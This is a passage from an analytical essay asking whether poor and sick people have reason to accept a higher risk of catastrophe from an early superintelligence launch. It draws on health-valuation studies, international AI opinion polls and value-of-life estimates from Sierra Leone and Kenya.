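This comparison is weak evidence about poor people. Being ill is different from being poor, and the patients were receiving care at American teaching hospitals. The researchers excluded people who did not speak English, were in hospice care or could not understand the task. Tsevat's explanation is that people adapt to conditions they once thought unbearable. Poor people may adapt too, but it is debatable whether a preference formed under deprivation shows what is good for someone.

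Other studies of the sick give mixed evidence. *Health values of the seriously ill*, from the SUPPORT study, reports an average value of 0.73 among 1,438 patients whose illnesses were expected to kill about half of them within six months. That is lower than the average for the very old but still far above the one-third in the poverty example. However, *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016) cites studies in which a large minority of respondents, and sometimes a majority, rated conditions such as severe dementia as worse than death. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a survey in which most seriously ill patients would refuse a treatment if they would survive it with severe disability. So people do not always prefer to stay alive, and some of the very poor may live in conditions that they would give up a great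 deal of time to escape, though we would have to ask each person to find out.

Someone who shares Bostrom's hopes can reply that excellent health is the wrong comparison, because life after superintelligence could be far better than any life today. That may be right, but then being poor now would make less difference to a person's threshold, because even a comfortable life today would look poor by comparison. Suppose life after success is ten times as good as a comfortable life now and thirty times as good as a poor one. If success also means 60 years instead of 40, the comfortable person's threshold is 93 percent and the poor person's is 98 percent. That gap is about a tenth as wide as it was when life after success was no better than a comfortable life today.

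### What about the people she would leave behind, or take with her?

A failed AI launch would kill a person's children along with her, whereas a failed operation would kill only the patient. How much a poor person has to lose from a launch therefore depends partly on how much other people's lives matter to her.

Family ties affect how people value their own remaining years. *Time trade-off with someone to live for* (Hansen, Stavem and Rand, 2021) analysed interviews with 430 people in Norway, who each valued ten imaginary states of ill health. Those with both a partner and a child under 18 were willing to give up an average of 5.4 years of life to avoid one of these states, compared with 7.2 years for those with neither. Having a partner or a child made more difference than sex or education did. A Dutch study by Krol and colleagues (2016), included in the review *Preferences for health-related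 quality of life*, found effects in both directions. Respondents who believed their loved ones would miss them put a higher value on living in poor health, while those who thought about being a burden to them put a lower value on it.

If these findings apply here, a poor mother of small children may have a great deal to lose, however little she earns. But the findings concern deaths that leave a family behind. Part of a mother's fear of dying is that her children will grow up without her. That fear wouldn't apply to extinction, which would kill her children too, but most mothers would regard their deaths as worse.

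Bostrom's guess that concern for kin roughly cancels out is reasonable for a population as a whole. If grandchildren care as much about their grandmother as she does about them, counting both concerns gives each generation the same additional weight.

Concern for family does not cancel out for Esnart, because nearly everyone she loves has longer to live than she does. Suppose that each of her four grandchildren has 55 years left and would have 75 after a successful launch. If she values a year of each grandchild's life as much as a year of her own, she and her grandchildren can expect a total of 223 years without a launch and 330 after a successful one, and her threshold falls from 90 percent to 32 percent. If a grandchild counts Esnart's years equally with his own, his threshold rises from 27 percent to 45 percent. Concern for family therefore brings the thresholds of the old and the young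 closer together, which weakens the claim that the old and the sick have a special interest in an early launch, even if it does not change the best launch date for the whole population.

These figures are based on a modest medical gain. If each grandchild stood to live 1,400 years, Esnart's threshold would be 96 percent, higher than when she thought only of herself.

People may also care about their village, their church or their language, and about whether there will be human beings in three hundred years. A person-affecting view can include such concerns if it counts what living people want as part of their interests. Unlike concern for kin, these concerns give no obvious reason to launch superintelligence earlier, except to someone who thinks it would make humanity more likely to survive.

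Caring about humanity's survival lowers the risk of catastrophe a person would accept, by an amount that depends on how much she cares. Suppose a comfortable person with 40 years left to live regards the end of humanity as a loss equal to those 40 years, on top of her own death. If successful AI would give her 60 years of life, the highest risk she would accept falls from 33 to 20 percent. If it would give her 1,400 years, the highest risk falls only from 97 to 94 percent. Most people do little in daily life for generations they will never meet, which suggests that they may give humanity's survival little weight. But there is no reason to expect poor people to give it less weight than rich people do, so in this respect they have as much to lose.

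### What would happen without superintelligence?

Bostrom's simplest rule compares launching AI with life continuing as it is now. But poverty and disease can also fall by ordinary means, and every improvement gives people more to lose in a catastrophe and more time to wait for a launch.

He allows for this in the case of mortality. He writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, until safety research had made the risk minimal. People would be about as likely to die in those 50 years as they now are in less than ten. He also considers a version in which the yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old once researchers have a system that is ready to deploy. The best pause before full deployment gets longer, but not dramatically, because most of the safety gains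 come soon after researchers can work with the finished system, and because people discount the distant future. At a lower discount rate, some of the pauses become very long.

Bostrom tests eight scenarios for the speed and timing of safety research, but he does not estimate how likely mortality is to fall without superintelligence. He says only that a medical breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

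A rich person needs a breakthrough of that kind to live much longer than people do now, but many poor people could live much longer with medicine that already exists. Esnart's kidneys are failing, and in a rich country she could have dialysis or a transplant. Suppose dialysis would give her fifteen more years instead of three. In the now-or-never choice, the highest risk worth accepting for her falls from 90 percent to 50 percent. If she can also wait, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, her best launch date moves from today to nine years from now, when the risk would be 19 percent.

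Rising incomes have a similar effect. If a poor woman could expect her quality of life to average 0.6 over her remaining years instead of 0.3, her threshold for a launch that offers 60 years instead of 40 would fall from 78 to 56 percent. Some of the improvement may come from AI far short of superintelligence, such as the pest-detection tools in Tanzania. A well-designed delay to superintelligence would not take those tools away.

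A pause might not be safe for the poor. Bostrom lists clumsy regulation that slows useful applications and an economic recession among the ways a pause could go wrong. A recession would hit people without savings hardest. He also thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall if they change sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, because nearly superintelligent systems could help people make new biological weapons or set off a major war. When he doubles the yearly risk of death at that point, the best pause becomes somewhat shorter. If Singh and Vale are right that poorer societies are more vulnerable to such shocks, waiting through that period would harm their people most.

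Doubting that new cures would reach the poor is also in tension with expecting their lives to improve during a delay. A critic who says that new cures would not reach Esnart, because the old ones never did, should also doubt that she will get dialysis during the delay. An advocate of speed who expects the new cures to reach her has to explain why dialysis, which rich countries have had for decades, still hasn't.

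A consistent pessimist might give her a 1 in 10 chance of getting the new cure and no chance of dialysis, which makes her threshold 47 percent. A consistent optimist would expect her to get either treatment, which makes it 50 percent. A threshold of 90 percent requires assuming that she has no chance of getting dialysis but is certain to get the new cure. That could be true if superintelligence made the cure so cheap and easy to deliver that a market town in Malawi could use it without a specialist or reliable electricity.

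## What do people in poorer countries say about AI and its dangers?

The thresholds discussed so far all come from formulas, and the people those formulas describe had no part in choosing the numbers. Since 2024, pollsters have asked roughly 200,000 people about AI, many of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The usual summary is that people in poorer countries are hopeful about AI and people in rich countries are afraid of it.

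That summary does not distinguish between four questions: whether AI will bring benefits, whether it is worrying, whether it could cause human extinction, and how much risk of extinction would be acceptable for the sake of the benefits. Esnart might expect AI to help her sell tomatoes and fear that it will take her son's job. She might never have heard that it could kill everyone, and might refuse to accept a one-in-five chance of that if she were told about it. Pollsters often ask the first two questions but rarely the third. None of the polls described below reports an answer to the fourth.

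### Will AI bring benefits?

For its annual AI Monitor, the polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. In India, 80 percent agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, as did 77 percent in Indonesia and 66 percent in South Africa, compared with 38 percent in the United States and 34 percent in Canada.

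Ipsos also asked whether AI would make people's own health better, worse or no different in the next three to five years. In India 64 percent expected an improvement, as did 51 percent in both South Africa and Peru, compared with 27 percent in the United States and 24 percent in Britain. Respondents in the first three countries are evidently more confident than Sahebi and Formosa that the gains will reach them, though they were probably thinking of a chatbot that explains symptoms rather than a new drug.

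Other polls show a similar pattern. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a June 2026 poll in which the British research firm Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Respondents in Nigeria were the most likely, on balance, to think that AI would make society better, followed by those in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most negative.

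The polling company Gallup is asking people about AI in more than 140 countries this year and published results for the first 37 in September. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across these countries, though worry is high in the West. In 34 of the 37, more adults express positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

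Young people in poorer countries are particularly hopeful that AI will improve education. In 2026, the charity Restless Development and researchers at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in Angola, Kenya, India, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, with Britain for comparison. The researchers report in the South African magazine Stuff that nearly 80 percent expected AI to improve their education and learning, and half expected it to improve their job prospects within five years. Only 14 percent already earned money directly from AI tools. In more detailed answers, some complained that the tools are "Americanised" and handle languages such as Shona and Luganda badly.

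### Does it worry them?

People who expect benefits often worry as well. In the Ipsos poll, 79 percent of Indian respondents agreed that AI products make them excited, and 63 percent agreed that they make them nervous. Because the shares add up to 142 percent, at least 42 percent must have agreed with both statements. In Thailand the overlap is at least 38 percent. Indians are about as nervous as Americans (64 percent), but only 33 percent of Americans are excited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, draws on earlier rounds of the same poll. It reports that between 2024 and 2025 the share of Indians who were nervous rose by 14 points, more than in any other country, while the share who were excited rose by 2.

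Some of the people most excited about AI also expect it to take their jobs. More than half of respondents in Thailand, Malaysia, India and Indonesia told Ipsos that AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with a quarter in the United States.

Gallup found that a single scale captures people's feelings about AI poorly when it tested its survey questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* reports that the draft asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future. Many participants refused to choose, and one woman in India called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about individual feelings, such as happiness, sadness and worry.

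The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, instead asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In spring 2025 it surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus separate samples in the United States. Interviewers visited people in person in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Turkey. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results, which look much less positive than those of Ipsos. In all nine countries with in-person interviews, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited, although in India the difference was only three points.

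The research firm GlobeScan used a third wording, asking 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories in July and August 2025 how serious a global problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" are. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the answers of Generation Z, the youngest adults. The table compares the three polls in five middle-income countries and the United States.

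| Country | Excited, Ipsos 2026 | Nervous, Ipsos 2026 | Mainly excited, Poushter and colleagues | Mainly concerned, Poushter and colleagues | Generation Z calling the dangers "very serious", GlobeScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 14% | 32% | 39% |
| South Africa | 68% | 53% | 18% | 30% | 39% |
| Mexico | 63% | 51% | 13% | 35% | 33% |
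| Brazil | 52% | 41% | 10% | 48% | 23% |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Ipsos found that 76 percent of Indonesians were excited about AI, while Pew found that 14 percent were. Much of the gap comes from the wording, because Ipsos counts someone who is both excited and nervous as excited, while Pew usually puts them in a middle category, which 49 percent of Indonesians chose. Wording probably doesn't fully explain the results in Brazil. Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans when Pew interviewed them at home, but far less nervous than Americans when they answered Ipsos online. The two polls may have reached different groups of Brazilians.

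Poorer countries also differ from one another. In the GlobeScan poll, 34 percent of Generation Z respondents in Kenya call the dangers of AI very serious, compared with 28 percent in Nigeria, 19 percent in Vietnam and 12 percent in Thailand. The Thai figure is among the lowest in the poll, even though 61 percent of Thai respondents told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous. Being nervous about AI products is evidently different from considering AI a grave problem for the world.

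Pew Research Center repeated its survey in more countries between February and May 2026. Its report, *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), compares 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones, including Bangladesh, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Its figures are medians across the countries in each group.

| Answer | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
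|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the next 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| More concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |

People in middle-income countries are less worried about AI than people in rich ones, but they are no more likely to be mainly excited. They are also less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, partly because more of them are unsure. Among those with an opinion, about 71 percent in high-income countries still expect fewer jobs, compared with 55 percent in middle-income ones. These figures are approximate, since the medians for the two answers may come from different countries. Pew Research Center also finds that expectations about jobs and inequality track a country's GDP per person much more closely than concern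 and excitement do.

### Do they think it could kill everyone?

Few pollsters ask about extinction. In August 2024, The Elders, a group of former political leaders and other public figures, commissioned a poll on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. It surveyed 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Elders' *Existential threats* presents the results, but despite the title, the poll did not ask about extinction. Sixty percent of respondents saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 71 percent for pandemics and 76 percent for climate change.

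A threat can be significant without being existential. When the pollsters asked about particular dangers, 81 percent of respondents worried about losing jobs to automation, and 80 percent feared cyberattacks that use AI. Someone who answered with these dangers in mind would count towards the 60 percent without ever having considered extinction. Twenty-nine percent said they knew little or nothing about the risks of AI. The poll shows that many people in these five countries take AI seriously as a danger, but it doesn't show whether they expect it to end humanity.

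The GlobeScan question leaves the same gap. Each respondent could take "the dangers of artificial intelligence" to mean fake videos, unemployment or the death of everyone.

The Public First poll comes closer. GZERO Media reports that the most common fears included loss of human control over advanced AI, job losses and misuse, and that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". GZERO Media does not say how many of these respondents live in poorer countries. People could also lose control of AI without dying out, although most arguments that AI could cause extinction involve people losing control of it.

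At least some people outside the rich countries have feared, unprompted, that AI could kill people. In Gallup's test interviews, a South African man proudly described ChatGPT as his company's fifteenth employee, but worried about jobs in his country. He then said, "This thing is gonna kill us", because it would know how people think and where they are weak. He uses ChatGPT despite this fear. He also owns a business, so he is hardly an example of the poor.

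The available percentages come mainly from countries that pollsters survey more often. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* catalogues 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries and groups similar ones together. Its group on concern about extinction from AI covers one country, and its group on how people perceive that risk covers two. The catalogue may be incomplete, but it suggests that questions about extinction are not among the standard ones pollsters ask across countries.

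### How much risk would they accept?

To estimate the highest risk people would accept from AI, a poll would have to specify both the possible gain and the probability of catastrophe. Someone who agrees that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may be weighing homework help against online scams, not a cure for ageing against a chance of extinction.

Pollsters have asked about some trade-offs involving AI. When Ipsos asked whether AI's potential benefits for society outweigh its environmental costs, 71 percent of respondents in India and 60 percent in South Africa agreed, compared with 34 percent in the United States. In a 2025 Ipsos and Google survey reported by Stanford HAI, 58 percent of respondents worldwide said the priority should be to advance science, medicine and other fields, while 41 percent said it should be to protect industries through regulation. These answers suggest that many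 people would accept some harm in exchange for progress. But the questions were about harm to the environment and to industries, which people can repair, and not about the risk of human extinction.

People can like AI products and still want researchers to slow down. This year, 85 percent of Chinese respondents told Ipsos that AI products do more good than harm. In a review of earlier research, The Elders cite a finding that 79 percent of Chinese respondents think AI development should pause. They do not name the poll, so the figure is uncertain. If both figures are roughly right, many people in China hold both views.

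Enthusiasm about AI may also depend on trusting someone to keep it under control. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89 percent of Indians and 74 percent of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans. Fewer Nigerians trusted Nigeria to do so (46 percent) than trusted the United States or China (79 percent each). In 19 of the 25 countries surveyed, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned.

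This could mean that excited people are more trusting in general, or that they like AI partly because they expect governments to make it safe. If the second is true, it would be a mistake to treat their enthusiasm as consent to a dangerous launch. The young people in the ten African and South Asian countries overwhelmingly wanted governments, not technology companies, to set the rules for AI, and 65 percent of respondents in The Elders' poll favoured more international governance of it.

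### Who is missing from the polls?

Online polls reach only people with internet access, who in poorer countries differ from the rest of the population. Ipsos treats its samples in 17 countries, nearly all of them rich, as representative of adults under 75. In the other 15, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa and Thailand, it describes respondents as "more urban, more educated, and/or more affluent" than the general population and says their answers reflect the views of its more connected members.

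In 12 countries, more than 60 percent of respondents were excited about AI. All but South Korea are among the 15 countries with connected samples. The sampling may not be the cause, since these countries also differ from Europe and North America in many other ways. But Argentina provides slight evidence that sampling matters. It is a middle-income country whose sample Ipsos considers representative, and only 43 percent of its respondents were excited, the lowest share among the six Latin American countries in the poll.

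Suppose an online panel can reach half of India's adults, and 79 percent of that half are excited. The share among all Indian adults could then be anywhere from 40 percent, if nobody in the other half is excited, to 90 percent, if everybody is. The poll provides almost no information about the poorest tenth of the country, who may not be in the sample at all.

Some evidence suggests that who answers the surveys does not fully explain the optimism. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust and accept AI more and feel more positive about it, even after controlling for age and education. But everyone in the survey was already online, so this adjustment cannot show what people who are offline think. Stanford HAI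 notes that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. The "emerging economies" with the most positive attitudes include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are richer than much of Europe.

The survey of young Africans and South Asians shows how unrepresentative a sample can be. Two-thirds of its respondents use AI every day, while Microsoft estimates that only 15.4 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the developing world used a generative AI tool at all in the first quarter of this year (myRepublica, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, 2026). Young adults use AI more than older people, but that can't account for a difference this large. The researchers don't explain in their article how they recruited people, and the 1,864 respondents average only about 170 for each of the eleven countries. More than half of the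 respondents in every African country except Nigeria said that the high price of mobile data limited their use of AI. People who can't afford the data to use AI at all are unlikely to have filled in the survey.

Interviewers who visit people at home avoid much of this problem, but many of the people they interview have never heard of AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 49 percent of Kenyans, 43 percent of Indonesians, 35 percent of Indians and 32 percent of Nigerians said they had heard or read nothing at all about it. Another 19 percent of Indians gave no answer. In the 2026 survey, 4 percent of people in Bangladesh had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 53 percent in Singapore, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026). Awareness is growing quickly in some places. In Nigeria, the share who had heard a lot rose by 14 percentage points in a year.

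Many people who know nothing about AI will still give an opinion on it. Pew's interviewers first described AI as something "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. When they later asked how its growing use made people feel, only 10 percent of Kenyans gave no answer. Yet 53 percent had heard nothing about AI or could not say whether they had, so at least 43 percent of the sample expressed a feeling about something they had not reported hearing of before the interview. Their answers may reflect their attitude to technology or to being questioned by a stranger. They can't be considered views of superintelligence, which Pew's description did not mention.

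Gallup instead asks first whether people have heard of AI, and asks how they feel about it only if they have. This avoids recording meaningless answers, but Gallup's results on optimism therefore describe only people who have heard of AI. In a country like Kenya, that might leave out half of all adults, and probably most of the poorest.

A poll conducted only in English or Hindi also leaves out people who speak neither. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 21 countries in 36 languages. The agency describes the survey as representing 63 percent of the world's population.

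Even a perfectly representative national sample would contain few very poor people. Outside the United States, Pew's 2025 survey averaged about 1,180 respondents per country. In a country where one adult in ten lives on less than $3 a day, a sample of that size would include about 118 extremely poor people, and the margin of error on their answers would be about nine percentage points. Pew's 2026 comparison covers 36 countries, none of them low-income, so it leaves out people like Esnart in Malawi.

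### Do poorer people within a country think differently?

Polls that break answers down by income do not suggest that poverty makes people keener on AI. Across the 32 countries it surveyed, Ipsos finds that people with higher incomes are "the least nervous, the most positive" and use AI tools the most. This may be partly because they already benefit more from the tools. Among workers in high-income households, 70 percent said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 60 percent in middle-income households and 54 percent in low-income ones.

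People in poorer countries tend to be more positive about AI than people in richer ones, but in the Ipsos poll, respondents with higher incomes are more positive than those with lower incomes. Both can be true because a country's average reflects its politics, its press, its recent growth and the age of its people as well as their incomes. Anyone who infers from India's optimism that poor Indians are optimistic commits the ecological fallacy, which is to assume that a pattern among groups also holds among the individuals in them. Ipsos reports its income comparison only for all 32 countries together, so the pattern could be different within India. Its low-income respondents are also all people with an internet connection who join online panels.

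Pew's face-to-face interviews reach further down the income scale and mostly find uncertainty there. In nearly every country in the 2026 survey, people with higher household incomes were more likely to have heard a lot about AI. In the Philippines, 53 percent of people with higher incomes had heard a lot, compared with 26 percent of those with lower incomes. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in many middle-income countries, people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Much of the difference arises because poorer and less educated people more often said they were unsure. The lower share of poor people expecting job losses therefore doesn't show that the poor are relaxed about AI, since many of them have not formed an opinion.

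Education is another rough proxy for poverty, since poor people tend to have less of it. In about half the countries in Pew's 2025 survey, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. None of these breakdowns uses an international poverty line, such as $3 a day. A "lower-income" Filipino has less money than other Filipinos, but may live on $6 to $9 a day.

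Bostrom's argument also applies to the old, and the polls have more detail on age. In 18 of Pew's 25 countries, adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. In Brazil, 60 percent of the older group and 32 percent of the younger group were mainly concerned, and in South Africa the figures were 35 and 26 percent. In the Ipsos poll, by contrast, people under 35 were both the most excited and the most nervous. Bostrom's claim is about old people's interests, not their opinions, so these answers don't count against it. For the same reason, optimistic answers in India or Nigeria don't count in its favour.

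## How do poor people trade risk to life against gain when the choice is real?

People choosing a boat, a job or a well may have to give up money or time for a little more safety, unlike people telling a pollster what they think about AI. Economists study such choices to estimate how much people will give up. Jones built his model on one such estimate for Americans. There are far fewer estimates for poorer countries, and they differ enormously.

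### What the value of a statistical life measures

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $50 to remove it. Together they would pay $500,000 to prevent one death on average, so economists say the value of a statistical life in this group is $500,000. Nobody in the group has agreed to die for that sum, and the figure applies only to small risks. Someone who would pay $50 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk would probably want far more than $50,000 to accept a 1-in-10 risk.

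The value of a statistical life rises with income because the payment has to come out of a budget. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, $50 is about an eighth of one percent of a year's consumption. For Esnart, who lives on $2.50 a day, it is twenty days of food, rent and everything else. If she gave up the same share of her yearly consumption, she would pay about $1.14, and the value for people like her would be $11,400. She might well pay less, because her money goes first to food.

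A low figure can therefore mean that someone cares little about staying alive or that she badly needs each dollar, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. If AI mainly makes people richer, her need for money is a real reason for her to accept more risk. But if it mainly lengthens lives, what she can afford to pay for safety is weak evidence of whether the risk is worth it to her.

### Crossing the water to Freetown

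Sierra Leone's international airport lies across a wide estuary from the capital, Freetown, and there is no bridge. In *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, León and Miguel (2016) used the crossing to estimate how travellers value their lives. They interviewed 561 people in 2012 about 1,793 current and earlier trips, and calculated the danger of each way of crossing from accidents since 2005.

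| Option | Ticket | Total travel time | Deaths per 100,000 passenger trips | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | $0.50–2 | 100 minutes | 4.43 | 57% |
| Water taxi | $35–40 | 35 minutes | 2.55 | 25% |
| Hovercraft | $35–50 | 28 minutes | 3.88 | 16% |
| Helicopter | $70–80 | 12 minutes | 18.41 | 2% |

Taking a $40 water taxi instead of a $2 ferry costs $38 more, saves 65 minutes and cuts the risk of death by 1.88 in 100,000. If a traveller's time is worth $30 an hour, the time saved is worth $32.50, so she pays only $5.50 for the extra safety, and the water taxi is the better choice if she values her life at more than about $290,000. If her time is worth $10 an hour, she pays about $27 for the extra safety, and the water taxi is the better choice only if she values her life at more than about $1.4 million. A low earner who takes the ferry may therefore value her life more than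 a high earner who takes the water taxi does.

León and Miguel allowed for this by valuing each traveller's time at her wage. They also adjusted for how people rated each option's comfort, noise and crowding. They put the value of a statistical life at $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others, most of whom came from rich countries. Both estimates are imprecise, with overlapping uncertainty ranges of about $400,000 to $1.14 million for Africans and $685,000 to $1.26 million for non-Africans. Before the adjustment for comfort, noise and crowding, the African estimate was $295,000.

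Most of the African travellers were far from poor. More than three-quarters had a university degree, and their average wage was about $62,000 a year after adjusting for local prices, more than the median American household's income. The average Sierra Leonean in the sample earned roughly 50 times the country's GDP per person. Some travellers were less well off. The median African respondent earned under $13 an hour, and 12 percent of the Sierra Leoneans were unemployed, but people who live on less than $3 a day rarely fly.

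The method also assumes that travellers know the risks, but many were wrong about them. While 63 percent correctly named the helicopter as the most dangerous option, 60 percent thought the ferry was the safest, and only 7 percent picked the water taxi, which had the best record. Among ferry passengers, 84 percent gave safety as a reason for their choice. The formula treats a man who takes the ferry because he thinks it is safe as if he were accepting extra danger to save money. León and Miguel checked whether better information mattered by leaving out people's first trips and by comparing Sierra Leoneans, who hear more about local accidents, with other Africans. Neither check changed the results significantly, but experienced travellers and locals may share the mistaken belief that the ferry is safest.

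Within the sample, doubling a traveller's wage raised the value she put on her life by only 2 to 3 percent. In the other studies that León and Miguel cite, doubling income raises it by from about a third to more than threefold. Jones's conclusion about the poor depends on the value people put on their lives rising steeply with income.

Travellers who expected to live longer did not value safety significantly more, and travellers who believed that fate controls their lives valued it less. The first result is only weak evidence against the idea that people with few years left are more willing to risk them. The average traveller was 40 and expected to live another 42 years, so there can't have been many people like Esnart among them.

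### Walking to cleaner water in Kenya

In *Spring Cleaning*, Kremer, Leino and colleagues studied much poorer people in rural western Kenya. A charity there sealed springs in concrete to keep dirt out of the water, and the researchers chose at random which springs it would protect first. Diarrhoea among young children in households using those springs fell by about a quarter. Most families could choose between several water sources, so the researchers could see how much further they would walk for cleaner water.

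On average, a household behaved as if a year of protected water was worth 32.4 days of work. Protection prevented about 3.2 cases of childhood diarrhoea per household each year, which implies that avoiding each case was worth about ten days of work. If deaths from diarrhoea fall in proportion to cases, families were giving up 8,742 working days, or 35 working years, for each child's death they prevented.

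In money, this is a tiny sum. People's answers to other questions implied that they valued a day spent fetching water at about nine cents, 7 percent of what they could have earned on a farm. At that rate, preventing a child's death was worth $769 to them. Valuing their time at a quarter of the farm wage raises the figure to $2,715, and at the full wage it would be about $11,000. Jones's figure for an American life is $10 million, or 250 years of average consumption. That is 13,000 times the $769 figure in dollars, but only about seven times as large if we compare years of consumption with years of work. This comparison is rough, but most of the gap in dollars comes from how little a Kenyan villager's time earns.

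Kremer and colleagues regard the $769 as an upper limit, because families may also have liked the protected springs for other reasons, such as clearer water. But treating it as an upper limit assumes that parents knew what the cleaner water did for their children. A typical child might have gone from five bouts of diarrhoea a year to four, which is hard to notice, and deaths are too rare for a family to connect with its choice of spring. Parents who did not see the connection may have valued their children's lives far more than one would infer from how far they walked. The researchers found that an extra year of using a protected spring made no difference to how far people would walk, but a year may be too short to learn from.

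People also said they valued clean water more than their walking implied. Their actual trips implied that a year of protection was worth $2.96 to them, while their rankings of the available sources implied $4.96. When the researchers asked how much they would pay, the average answer was $17.64. Respondents who were first asked about 500 shillings gave answers about twice as high as those first asked about 250. If answers about a familiar spring can be this unstable, answers about superintelligence could be even less stable.

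The low Kenyan figure fits an earlier model by Jones and the economist Robert Hall, in which the value of a life can rise with the square of consumption. Kremer and colleagues calculate that this version of the model would value a life at between $477 and $1,603 in the area they studied. But they also cite studies of factory workers in India and Taiwan that estimate $500,000 to $1 million, hundreds of times their own figure. Differences in income can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The studies measure different things (a parent's walk for a child's health, a worker's pay for a dangerous job), and a threshold for AI risk would depend heavily on which study it was based on.

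### Gambling with small sums

Another approach is to offer people in many countries the same gambles and see who takes them. L'Haridon and Vieider did this with 2,939 students in 30 countries in *All over the map* (2019). Each student chose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a lottery, such as a 50% chance of winning 20 euros, converted to local purchasing power. At the end the experimenters picked one choice at random and paid it out. The average student could expect to earn about 18 euros in an hour.

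Students in poorer countries took more risks on average. Those in Ethiopia, Nicaragua, Nigeria and Peru were among the most willing to gamble for gains, and those in Germany, Australia and the United States were among the least. L'Haridon and Vieider report that a representative sample of rural Ethiopians made similar choices in the same kind of task, which suggests that the pattern isn't just due to students in poor countries coming from unusually rich families.

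Within countries the pattern usually reverses, and people with higher incomes take more risks. Both patterns can hold at once, as they do for optimism about AI. Suppose people are offered a coin flip that pays 20 euros or nothing. Ethiopian traders would give it up for no less than 12 euros for certain, and Ethiopian farm labourers for no less than 10. German shop owners would settle for 9 and German cleaners for 7. The richer group is keener to gamble in each country, yet the Ethiopian labourers are keener than the German shop owners. The pattern within countries may arise because people with savings can absorb a loss more easily than people without them. Nobody has convincingly explained the pattern between countries. L'Haridon and Vieider point to theories in which economic growth and attitudes to risk affect each other, and call for more research.

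The difference between countries is also less certain than the experiment suggests. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports on the Global Preferences Survey, which covers 80,000 people in 76 countries and uses survey questions rather than real gambles. Preferences in that survey vary more within countries than between them. According to l'Haridon and Vieider, another analysis of the same data found only a weak link between a country's GDP and its people's willingness to take risks. In their own experiment, a student's country accounted for just 13 percent of the variation in one main measure of risk-taking for gains, so knowing that someone is Ethiopian does little to predict how willing she is to take risks.

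Even a reliable pattern in such games might not carry over to choices about extinction. The most anyone could lose was 20 euros, which the experimenters had given them beforehand, so nobody was risking their own savings, let alone their children. L'Haridon and Vieider treat each extra euro as equally valuable, which is reasonable for small sums, but they note that this assumption would not suit large stakes.

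Some of the details even point towards caution. In the one lottery where students could win or lose, they typically demanded a possible gain about twice the possible loss, and this reluctance was stronger in poorer countries. Students in Ethiopia and Cambodia strongly disliked small chances of a loss, but gambled readily when a loss was likely anyway. If that pattern extends to life and death, healthy people there might reject a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, while someone like Esnart, who expects to die soon, might accept it because of her illness rather than her poverty.

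### Saving lives or raising incomes

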